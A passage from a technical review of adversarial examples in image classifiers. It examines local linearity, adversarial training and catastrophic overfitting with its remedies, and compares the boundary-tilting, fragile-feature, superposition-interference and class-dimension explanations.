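| One region | *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*: false, since the line crosses many regions | Untargeted FGSM |
| Accurate prediction | *How Local Is Local Enough?*: usually holds to 10% tolerance only for changes well below one grey level | Random and most sensitive directions, ODIN, untargeted DeepFool |
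| Steady gradient | *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*: false, with an average difference above 250% | Untargeted FGSM |
| Flat boundary | Paiton and colleagues: curved near ordinary images | Untargeted attack |
| Flat boundary | Vrabel and colleagues: the loss peaks between two inputs of the same predicted class, which flat boundaries alone don't rule out | Targeted attack, but the line starts at a different photograph |

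None of these studies tracks the logits of an ordinarily trained network along the path from a photograph to a targeted adversarial example made from it. Melamed and colleagues plotted logits along such paths when they tested MALT, but only on attack-resistant networks.

The distances allow a rough estimate of what such a test would find. In grey levels, the ImageNet targets that Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack reached lay at average distances of about 0.16 for the easiest class, 0.47 for an average one and 1.09 for the least likely. (Their network, Inception v3, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels.)

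For the three encoders trained on labelled images, the median departure scale in random directions is 0.12 to 0.16 grey levels. The easiest targets lie at about this distance, and an average target is three to four times as far. Along ODIN's gradient-sign direction, the median departure scale is shorter, between 0.015 and 0.13 grey levels. This comparison is across different networks, and nobody has measured the departure scale along the direction of a targeted attack. But unless targeted attack directions are unusually linear, most targets on ImageNet lie well beyond the range in which the first gradient predicts the logits accurately.

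Errors of this size can make a targeted step fail even when every logit moves in the predicted direction. Suppose the target and a rival class start with equal logits, and the linear approximation predicts that a step will raise the target's logit by 10 and the rival's by 8. If the target's logit rises by 45 per cent of the predicted amount and the rival's by 60 per cent, the increases are 4.5 and 4.8, so the rival ends with the higher logit.

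## Why networks trained to resist attacks can be more linear

Many measurements suggest that networks trained to resist attacks are more linear than ordinary ones. This conflicts with the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) that linearity makes networks vulnerable, which implies that resistant networks should be less linear. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's loss curved much less around test images after 20 more passes of training on adversarial examples. The paper calls it "somewhat surprising", given the 2014 account, that resisting attacks requires lower curvature.

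The extra training also changed how much an attacker gains from taking many steps. The table gives the network's accuracy when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, recomputing the gradient lowered accuracy from 38 per cent to almost zero. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy by only about four points. The network had become much harder to fool, but an attacker could do nearly as well with one gradient as with 20.

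### Steep and gentle linear losses

An attack can raise the loss in two ways: by following the slope at the original input, or by exploiting whatever the slope fails to predict. Under a maximum-norm budget ε, the slope can contribute at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The rest is at most γ(ε, x), the largest error of the linear prediction within the budget. So for any allowed change d,

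|L(x + d) − L(x)| ≤ ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) + γ(ε, x)

The bound guarantees resistance only if both terms are small. Linearity takes care of the second term and does nothing about the first.

Suppose the loss at an input is 0.1 and the budget is 8/255. The table shows three possible losses along the FGSM direction. The gradient entries add up to 50 in the steep case and 2 in the other two.

| Loss along the FGSM direction | Rise from the slope | Rise from curvature | Loss after the attack | Probability of the true class |
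|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep and linear | 1.57 | 0 | 1.67 | 19% |
| Gentle and linear | 0.06 | 0 | 0.16 | 85% |
| Gentle at first, then curving upwards | 0.06 | 1.57 | 1.73 | 18% |

The loss is linear both in the steep case that Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind and in the gentle case that a defender wants.

A loss can't be steep, close to zero and linear in every direction, however. In the steep case, a step in the reverse direction would take a linear loss from 0.1 down to −1.47, but cross-entropy never falls below zero, so the linear prediction for that step must be wrong by at least 1.47. The same reasoning applies to any input:

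ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) ≤ L(x) + γ(ε, x)

Combined with the first bound, this means no attack within the budget can raise the loss above 2(L(x) + γ). If the loss starts at 0.1 and γ is also 0.1, the true class keeps a probability of at least 67 per cent. So when the network already classifies an input confidently and correctly, a loss that is linear throughout the budget can change only slightly within it.

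Logits have no lower limit, so they can be both steep and linear. Take a two-class classifier with exactly linear logits, in which the true class leads by 3. If the budget lets an attacker change that lead by up to 6, the γ of the loss is about 2.7. If the weights are smaller and the attacker can change the lead by only 0.5, γ is about 0.007. By this measure the second classifier is about 400 times as linear as the first, although the logits of both are perfectly linear. Some of the linearity that researchers find in the losses of resistant networks may therefore come from logits that change less under attack.

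### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out how curvature shortens the distance to an adversarial example, assuming two classes and a loss that is quadratic near the input. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the answer, ‖g‖ the length of the gradient, and ν the largest upward curvature in any direction. If the gradient points in the direction of that curvature, the loss rises by ‖g‖r + νr²/2 over a distance r. Setting this equal to c gives the shortest Euclidean distance to an adversarial example:

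r = (‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = c = 1, the distance is 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.2 when ν is 40. Halving the gradient doubles the distance when there is almost no curvature, but only increases it from 0.20 to 0.21 when ν is 40. A defence that shrinks gradients but leaves strong curvature in place therefore achieves very little.

When the gradient points elsewhere, the formula gives only a lower bound. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore moves in a direction where the loss curves strongly.

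To test whether low curvature produces resistance, they trained networks without adversarial examples and penalised curvature instead. Their method, CURE, adds a multiple of this term to the loss:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here z is a unit vector in the FGSM direction, and h is a fixed distance. The term measures how much the gradient changes over that distance. Measuring curvature at a single point would miss the bending of a ReLU network's logits, because they are exactly linear within each region.

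The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked images | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked images | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training with only two backward passes per update, whereas adversarial training against a strong attack needs around ten. Running the attack on the WideResNet for 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 41.1 per cent, and an attack that uses no gradients was less effective, lowering it to 44.5 per cent. So the network's robustness was not merely the result of gradients that were useless to the attacker.

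Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks resistant by lowering the curvature of the loss. Their results show that penalising curvature increases resistance, but they don't separate the effect of curvature from that of steepness. CURE doesn't penalise the size of the gradient, but reducing the curvature of a loss that is already close to zero tends to make it less steep too.

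### Penalising the error of the linear prediction

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Chongli Qin and colleagues penalise both terms of the bound. Their local linearity regularisation (LLR) trains a network to minimise

L(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|g·d*|

where d* is the allowed change at which the linear prediction is most wrong, and λ and μ are weights. Each update has to search for d*, much as adversarial training searches for an adversarial example, but the search can be much shorter. They report that penalising γ alone is enough in principle, and that adding the slope term helps in practice, especially on ImageNet.

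The experiments compared several defences on CIFAR-10, using networks with a smooth version of ReLU and perturbations of up to 8/255. The weak attack takes 20 gradient-sign steps, and the strongest targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Accuracy under the weak attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 48.56% | 45.43% |
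| TRADES | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training lost eight points under a stronger attack, while LLR lost three. This would be expected if LLR leaves less non-linearity for a better search to exploit. But TRADES, a form of adversarial training that limits how much the output probabilities change under attack, lost even less than LLR, although it doesn't penalise non-linearity directly.

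In 2019 LLR also set a record on ImageNet, with 47 per cent accuracy under a strong untargeted attack at 4/255, and it trained five times as fast as adversarial training. These results are of historical interest here. Qin and colleagues' more lasting result came from measuring γ in networks they had adversarially trained against attacks of different lengths. γ was of the order of 0.1 when the training attack took four or more steps, but of the order of 10 when it took one or two, so adversarial training can also make a network extremely non-linear.

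### How one-step adversarial training collapses

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every update has to run an attack first, so researchers have long tried to use only FGSM. Training then often goes well for a while and suddenly fails, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such failure, which happened around the 23rd pass through the data in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

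| Measurement on test images | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. Before the collapse, PGD's average loss was never more than 5 per cent above FGSM's, so FGSM's single step was almost as effective as PGD's many. After the collapse, the gradients at the two points were nearly at right angles, and the FGSM step no longer worked as an attack.

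A small example shows how training on FGSM examples can leave the loss curved. Let t be the fraction of the full FGSM step that the attacker takes, and suppose the loss is 0.1 + 6t − 6t². The slope at the start predicts a loss of 6.1 at the end of the step, but the true loss there is 0.1, the same as at the start. The loss peaks halfway along at 1.6, where the true class has a probability of only 20 per cent. FGSM takes the full step and misses this peak, while an iterative attack stops at it. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only at the end of the step, and a loss that peaks midway satisfies that objective as well as one that rises gently.

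Collapsed networks seem to have humps of this kind. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network using FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 but stayed high for a step of 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network resists only certain step lengths. It probably also explains why Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network held up against single steps but almost never survived an iterative attack.

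The collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become a type of edge detector known to amplify fine noise. On an unaltered image, this filter left most of its ReLU units off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find particular filters that caused the collapse.

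### Keeping the single step honest

The first popular remedy was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10 this raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps by shortening the average change, since the linear prediction is better over shorter distances, and that the randomness itself does nothing useful. To check this, they trained with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255 but shortened the step to 7/255, and stopped training before any collapse. Accuracy under PGD was 45.4 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent with the random start and 36.4 per cent with the full step.

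Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at budgets as large as 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 passes through the data. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so unlike LLR it doesn't directly push the gradient to be small. Linearity instead helps by keeping the one-step attack strong, and training against a strong attack makes the network resistant. Training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because it requires differentiating the gradient itself.

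ELLE avoids that cost. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, pick two random points x₁ and x₂ within the budget and a random point between them, a fraction a of the way from x₁ to x₂. The penalty is

(L((1 − a)x₁ + a·x₂) − (1 − a)·L(x₁) − a·L(x₂))²

This is an interpolation test that runs at every update. If the loss is 0.2 at x₁ and 0.6 at x₂, a linear loss would be 0.3 a quarter of the way from x₁ to x₂. If the true loss there is 0.9, the penalty is the squared difference, 0.36. The test needs only three values of the loss and no gradients with respect to the input. A version that adjusts the weight of the penalty during training works better, especially at large budgets.

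Experiments with a simple network in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggest that high local linearity is enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but isn't necessary. Catastrophic overfitting also doesn't always happen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none on ImageNet at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 4/255, even with plain FGSM training.

SORA, the most recent of these methods, adapts the attack to the curvature and adds no linearity penalty. Ordinary one-step training already computes two gradients, one to build the adversarial example and one at that example to update the weights. Extending the second calculation back to the input takes almost no extra computation, and comparing the two gradients shows how much the loss curves along the step. In one run on CIFAR-10, the cosine between the two gradients began to fall around update 3,775, about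 50 updates before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD.

To set the step length, SORA uses v, a running average of the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. The next longest step is

α₀ / (1 − v), up to a fixed maximum

where α₀ is a base length. A nearly linear loss has v close to 1, so the steps become long. On the hump above, the slope is 6 at the start and −6 at the end, so v is −1 and the rule halves the step. Half a step is exactly where the hump peaks, and for any loss with a quadratic hump the rule finds the top in the same way if α₀ is the length of the step just taken. SORA then draws a random length for each pixel, between zero and this longest step, so that the network can't adapt to a single length.

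Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA, with the same settings each time, prevented the collapse on every dataset and architecture they tried, and that it matched or beat earlier one-step methods in accuracy under attack.

### Fewer regions, flatter boundaries and the same short range

Successful adversarial training seems to make networks more linear by several measures. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur counted networks' linear pieces along lines in input space. Lines of the same length had up to five times fewer pieces after training against PGD, or after DiffAI, a method that trains on guaranteed bounds for a whole neighbourhood of each image. The FGSM direction also became more like a random direction. On MNIST, the median ratio of pieces in the FGSM direction to pieces in a random direction fell from 1.36 to 1.22 after PGD training and to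 0.98 after DiffAI. They leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network resistant or becoming resistant reduces the number of pieces.

The drop in linear regions may come partly from training that makes the hidden units less sensitive to the input. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, derive a formula for how densely regions are packed near the data. It adds up the gradient lengths of the hidden units, giving more weight to units that are close to switching on or off. A unit switches when its weighted sum crosses zero, which happens less often if the sum changes slowly as the input moves, so less sensitive units should leave fewer regions.

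Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundaries and moves them further from CIFAR-10 images. It affected the boundaries more than architecture or test accuracy did. In most cases, the 50 nearest directions also led to a wider mix of wrong classes, which could make it easier for a targeted attack to reach its target, though over a longer distance.

Adversarial training barely changed the departure scale, however, in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, where Szymkowiak and colleagues measured a family of ResNet-50 encoders trained with Euclidean budgets from 0.03 to 5. In random directions, the median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels at every budget, about the same as without adversarial training. Meanwhile, the predicted movement became roughly 40 times shorter (its squared length shrank by a factor of about 1,700), though some of this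 may be rescaling, since an embedding has no fixed unit. In their words, adversarial training "shrinks the linear prediction without extending the scale over which it holds".

### Relative and absolute errors

These findings can all be true, because the departure scale measures the error as a share of the predicted change, while curvature and γ measure it in absolute terms. Suppose that after a move of length t the output of an ordinary network has changed by 40t + 40t², and that of a resistant network by t + t². At t = 0.1:

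| Network | Predicted change | True change | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Resistant | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 10% |

Both networks first deviate from the linear prediction by 10 per cent at the same distance. But the resistant network has 40 times less curvature, and an attacker gains 40 times less from that curvature.

A network's linearity also depends on the direction in which it is measured. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured these encoders in random directions, while CURE and LLR straighten the loss in directions that an attacker would choose. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattened the boundary less noticeably in random directions than in those their attack produced.

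The effect also depends on the kind of adversarial training, and the results with maximum-norm budgets are less consistent. In the ResNet-50 encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, the median departure scale rose from 0.23 grey levels without adversarial training to 0.46 at a budget of 1/255 and 0.38 at 4/255, but fell to 0.09 at 8/255. At 4/255 it roughly tripled in two other architectures, from 0.13 to 0.42 in ConvNeXt-T and from 0.23 to 0.77 in ViT-S/16. So this training can lengthen the linear range in the relative sense too, but not reliably. In every case the range ends below one grey level, while the budgets allow changes of one to eight grey levels.

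That short range is compatible with the small gap between FGSM and PGD on resistant networks, because FGSM only needs a direction that stays effective out to the edge of the budget, not an accurate prediction of the loss. DeepFool depends more on accurate prediction because it steps just past the predicted boundary. On the same ResNet-50 encoders with Euclidean budgets, DeepFool's first step almost always changed the answer when the step was much shorter than the departure scale, and almost never did when it was longer.

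The best available evidence on targeted attacks comes from Melamed and colleagues, who found that logits closely matched their linear predictions. But all their networks were adversarially trained, which may explain much of the match. The result is therefore weak evidence about the ordinary ImageNet networks on which single targeted steps fail.

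## Other explanations of adversarial examples

The linear account explains how small changes add up once a network is sensitive to them, but not why training makes a network sensitive to changes that people barely notice. Most later explanations start from that question.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) used linear classifiers to criticise the linear account, which should be strongest for such classifiers.

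They first object that high dimension alone doesn't make a linear classifier vulnerable. The largest change an attacker can make to the score, εmn, grows with the number of inputs n, but the score is also a sum over n inputs. If the score grows just as fast, a larger image is no easier to attack. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s in MNIST from 28 to 200 pixels per side, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. An SVM looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Its error rate was 2.7 per cent at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits took a Euclidean distance of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

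They also built two classes of 100-by-100-pixel images that have no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary from a black image, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and a person would no longer call that image black either. The 2014 arithmetic also gives an ε of 0.5, since the weights are 1 on 5,000 pixels and the score is 2,500 away from the boundary.

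Finally, the perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet are faint, fine-grained noise.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real images vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. If a boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary, almost every real image keeps its label, but the boundary ends up very close to all of them. For bell-shaped data in two directions, tilting the boundary from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂ changes this share of the labels:

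(1/π) × [arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)]

Here r is the spread of the data in the low-variance direction divided by its spread in the other direction. With r = 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2 per cent of the labels. But for an image one unit from the upright boundary, the same tilt reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16 units.

Tanay and Griffin blame the tilt on overfitting. When they replaced 5 per cent of the black-and-white images with pure noise, the weight vector of an SVM that allowed some training errors stayed within 3 degrees of the difference between the two class averages. For an SVM that had to fit every training image, the angle was 87 degrees. The second SVM's adversarial examples contained the same kind of faint, fine-grained noise as GoogLeNet's, although the classifier was exactly linear. They conjecture that deep networks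 overfit in a similar way.

### What a defender of the linear account can reply

The best reply is that the score doesn't always grow as fast as the attack. On enlarged digits, the SVM's weights also form a smooth, enlarged digit, so their contributions to the score mostly add up and the score grows like n. In a network with random weights, the contributions mostly cancel, so the score grows like √n while an aligned attack still grows like n. This reasoning explains the √n growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for random networks and also found in trained ones.

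Regularisation, which keeps a model's weights or gradients small, may explain why the two results differ. The √n growth weakened under strong regularisation, and Tanay and Griffin mention that their SVM would have had a lower error rate with less regularisation. So their objection seems to hold for a well-regularised linear classifier but not for an ordinarily trained network.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found some support for the overfitting idea. Gradients differed greatly between training and test images. Training after the training loss had stopped falling could raise test accuracy, but it severely damaged robustness. The gain in test accuracy is hard to reconcile with overfitting, since a network that overfits should do worse on test images.

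Even with this reply, the black-and-white classes are a counterexample to the claim that linearity and high dimension are sufficient for adversarial examples. A defender has to add that training puts weight on directions people ignore.

High dimension may also allow a small change to move an input into a chosen class, whether or not the network is linear. With many dimensions, any region that contains a reasonable share of inputs lies near almost all the others. Suppose each of n input values independently follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A region that contains half of all inputs lies within 2.3 units of at least 99 per cent of them, and a region that contains only a thousandth lies within 5.4. The 3.1-unit difference stays the same as n grows, while the typical length of an input is √n, or 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

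Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend this kind of argument to targeted attacks, then report that real images violate its assumptions. As resolution rises, each class occupies an exponentially smaller share of the input space, so a robust classifier could in principle exist. In their experiments, though, targeted attacks needed only slightly more distortion than untargeted ones, and the difference shrank at higher resolutions.

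### Features that are predictive but fragile

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the directions a model is sensitive to are useful for classification. It defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true class, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst small change to the input. Training rewards every useful feature, including non-robust ones that people can't see.

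The main experiment used targeted adversarial examples as training data:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and run a 100-step attack until the network gives that answer. On CIFAR-10, the change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale.
3. Label the altered image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat".
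4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

Nearly all the labels in the new training set look wrong to a person. In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random. In the other, they gave all images of the same true class the same target, so the visible content of the images trained the new network to give the wrong answer.

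| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy. The attacks had evidently added something that helps to recognise the target class in real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues take this as evidence against boundary tilting, because a quirk from one network's overfitting would not help another network classify new images.

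The account doesn't need local linearity, since a feature can be any function, but it fits a linear classifier well. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that follow bell curves, for which the best classifier is linear. If the features are independent, each gets a weight of μ/σ², where ±μ are its averages in the two classes and σ is its spread. Suppose one feature has averages of ±1 and a spread of 1, and another has averages of ±0.05 and a spread of 0.02. The weights are then 1 and 125. The second feature deserves the larger weight because it alone classifies 99.4 per cent of inputs correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the first. But shifting the second feature by just 0.058 towards the other class moves an average input to the decision boundary.

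Geometrically, this is a boundary tilted along a direction of low variance, as Tanay and Griffin describe. The two accounts differ on whether that direction carries real information.

### Challenges to the feature account

The attack might slightly strengthen the visible features of the target class, which could account for part of the accuracy with random targets. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

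Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious problem by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network learns almost nothing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary targeted examples gave an accuracy of 62.0 per cent with random targets, close to the original result, and 33.4 per cent with fixed targets, about ten points below the original. They then changed the attack so that it fooled one network while an ensemble of identically trained networks still predicted the true class. Training on those examples gave 11.3 per cent with random targets and 7.8 per cent with fixed ones, about the same as guessing.

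Crawford and colleagues call examples of the second kind "adversarial bugs". To estimate how common they are in ordinary attacks, they ran targeted attacks on one network and measured how much the average output of four other copies changed. They divided this change by the typical difference between real images of the two classes to get a score. A score near 0 means that the attack barely changed the other copies' average output. At a maximum change of 1/255, 51.4 per cent of successful examples scored below 0.05. The share fell to 32.3 per cent at 3/255 and 0.1 per cent at 8/255, so bugs matter mainly for the smallest attacks. The cut-off of 0.05 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between bugs and features.

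The specially built bugs are also easily disrupted by random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes of the kind used in training. After these changes, they went back to the original label 85.7 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary targeted examples kept their target label 95.1 per cent of the time.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the fragile features help little in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts. They call the features shortcuts specific to one way of training. The finding weakens the claim that fragile features are as real as visible ones, but a shortcut that works for most classifiers is enough to explain why those classifiers share a weakness.

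The feature account is also in some tension with the ImageNet results of Liu and colleagues, whose targeted examples almost never made another network predict the target class. The two can be reconciled, because a new network trained on tens of thousands of altered images can learn a signal too weak to decide the answer on any single image.

### Interference between features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks represent features. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features then have to share directions, so changing one disturbs the others.

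Their toy model has k classes. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear layer compresses the input into m numbers, with m smaller than k, and a second linear layer turns these into k logits. The best Euclidean attack for raising class t's logit relative to class s's is

d ∝ Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where W is the matrix of the first layer, and wₜ and wₛ are the second layer's weights for the two classes. This is the same direction as in the distance formula for linear classifiers, written in terms of the two layers.

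A version with four classes and two dimensions illustrates the interference. Classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions along one axis, and classes 2 and 4 do the same along the other. With one input value per class, the logits are x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁ and x₄ − x₂. An attacker who wants class 2 instead of class 1 should lower x₁ and raise x₂, but also raise x₃ and lower x₄, even though x₃ and x₄ are unrelated to either class.

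| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Logit of class 1 | Logit of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Each value changed by 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The network now outputs class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. If each class had its own dimension, the attacker would have to raise x₂ above x₁, which would make class 2 the correct answer.

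In trained toy networks, iterative attacks closely followed the formula, with an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. This is expected because the logits are exactly linear. All 1,000 attacks failed when m equalled k and the classes no longer had to share directions, which is more informative than the close match to the formula.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers in which they limited the last layer before the logits to m numbers. They tested whether the overlap between class weights predicts how an attack changes the logits of every class except the true one and the one the attack reaches. The correlation fell from 0.89 with m = 2 to 0.16 with m = 10 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.61 with m = 20 to 0.34 with m = 100 on CIFAR-100.

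The highest correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because when a network's ten logits depend on only two numbers, any attack that raises one class over another will tend to move the other logits in roughly the predicted way. That network also classified only 58.7 per cent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3 per cent for m = 10. Strong weight decay provides better evidence. It produced correlations of up to 0.79 without an imposed limit on dimensions, because it led the network to use only a few.

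These tests can't show whether trained networks are locally linear, because they use the linear prediction to measure the attack's effect on each class. Stevinson and colleagues multiplied the attack by the gradient of each class's logit at the original image. They describe their account as a refinement of the linear one and claim that interference is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

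### Classes that fill the input space

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* blames the size of the regions that networks assign to each class. To explore a region, the paper starts from random noise images and follows the gradient towards a chosen class until the network gives it a probability above 90 per cent. It then measures how many directions the finished images vary in, using the participation ratio:

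(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

The λs are the variances along the principal directions. Equal variance in ten directions and none elsewhere gives a ratio of 10.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10. An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower ratios, but even the most resistant had a ratio of about 250.

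A simple model relates the dimension of a class region to its distance from an input. The squared distance between two random points in a unit cube averages 1/6 along each axis. If a class region extends freely in d of D directions, only the other D − d directions contribute to a point's distance from it, so the average squared distance is about (D − d)/6, omitting a term for the region's limited size. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, that is 509 for a region with 20 dimensions and 2 for one with 3,060. If class regions have such high dimension, every class is close to every input, so this account explains targeted examples as readily as untargeted ones, without requiring linearity.

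However, the measured dimension may partly result from that closeness. The noise images vary in all 3,072 directions, and if each has to move only slightly to reach the class, the finished images will vary in nearly as many. The paper's results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also suggest this, because a string of gibberish had a region of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

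A high dimension isn't sufficient for adversarial examples either. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, the right half of a noise image is mid-grey on average, so lightening it slightly moves the image into the white class. These noise images would vary in nearly all 10,000 directions, yet the real black and white images are far from the boundary. For trained CIFAR-10 networks, the paper did check that the distance from photographs to the boundary closely tracks the distance from noise.

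The paper also argues that the linear account cannot easily explain why iterative attacks work better than one-step attacks. This is a good objection to the claim that the first gradient predicts the loss out to the attack distance. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the logits are linear, since a curved loss alone can make extra steps necessary. It also has little force for networks trained to resist attacks, because iterative attacks on them work only slightly better than one-step attacks.

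### Rival causes and sources of direction

Each account leads to different expectations about the straight line from an input to a targeted example.

| Account | Does it need local linearity? | What one would expect along the line |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary tilting | No, though a flat boundary is enough | The target wins after a short move in a direction where real images hardly vary |
| Fragile features | No | The target's logit also rises in other networks trained on the same data |
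| Interference | Its formula does | Bystander logits rise or fall according to how their weights overlap with wₜ − wₛ |
| Dimension mismatch | No | The target is close, but the logits may take any shape on the way |

The dimension account conflicts most directly with the linear one because, if it is right, adversarial examples would be common however curved the network was. Boundary tilting conflicts with the linear account only in part. It contradicts the claim that linearity and high dimension are enough to produce adversarial examples, but a tilted linear classifier still has linear logits, and one gradient still gives the direction to the boundary.

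Fragile features and interference mainly explain the gradient's direction, the first by patterns in the data and the second by how a network stores them. Both explanations can hold for a nearly linear network. Ilyas and colleagues criticise the linear account because some adversarial examples violate local linearity and less linear classifiers are no more robust. These objections count against linearity as a complete explanation, but fragile features don't replace it, because they don't explain how far from an input its gradient remains accurate.

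An interpolation test on a single network couldn't distinguish a feature from a bug, but tracking a second network's logits along the same line might. The shape of the loss near the end of the line could also help. Crawford and colleagues plotted the target's loss around a few finished examples and found a sharp minimum around bugs, but about the same curvature around feature-based examples as around ordinary images. They plotted the loss only in random directions, so it is unknown whether the same contrast appears along the line of the attack. Targeted speech examples almost never transfer between networks, which makes them look like bugs, but they could also fail to transfer if they relied on a shared feature too weak to determine every frame of a sentence.
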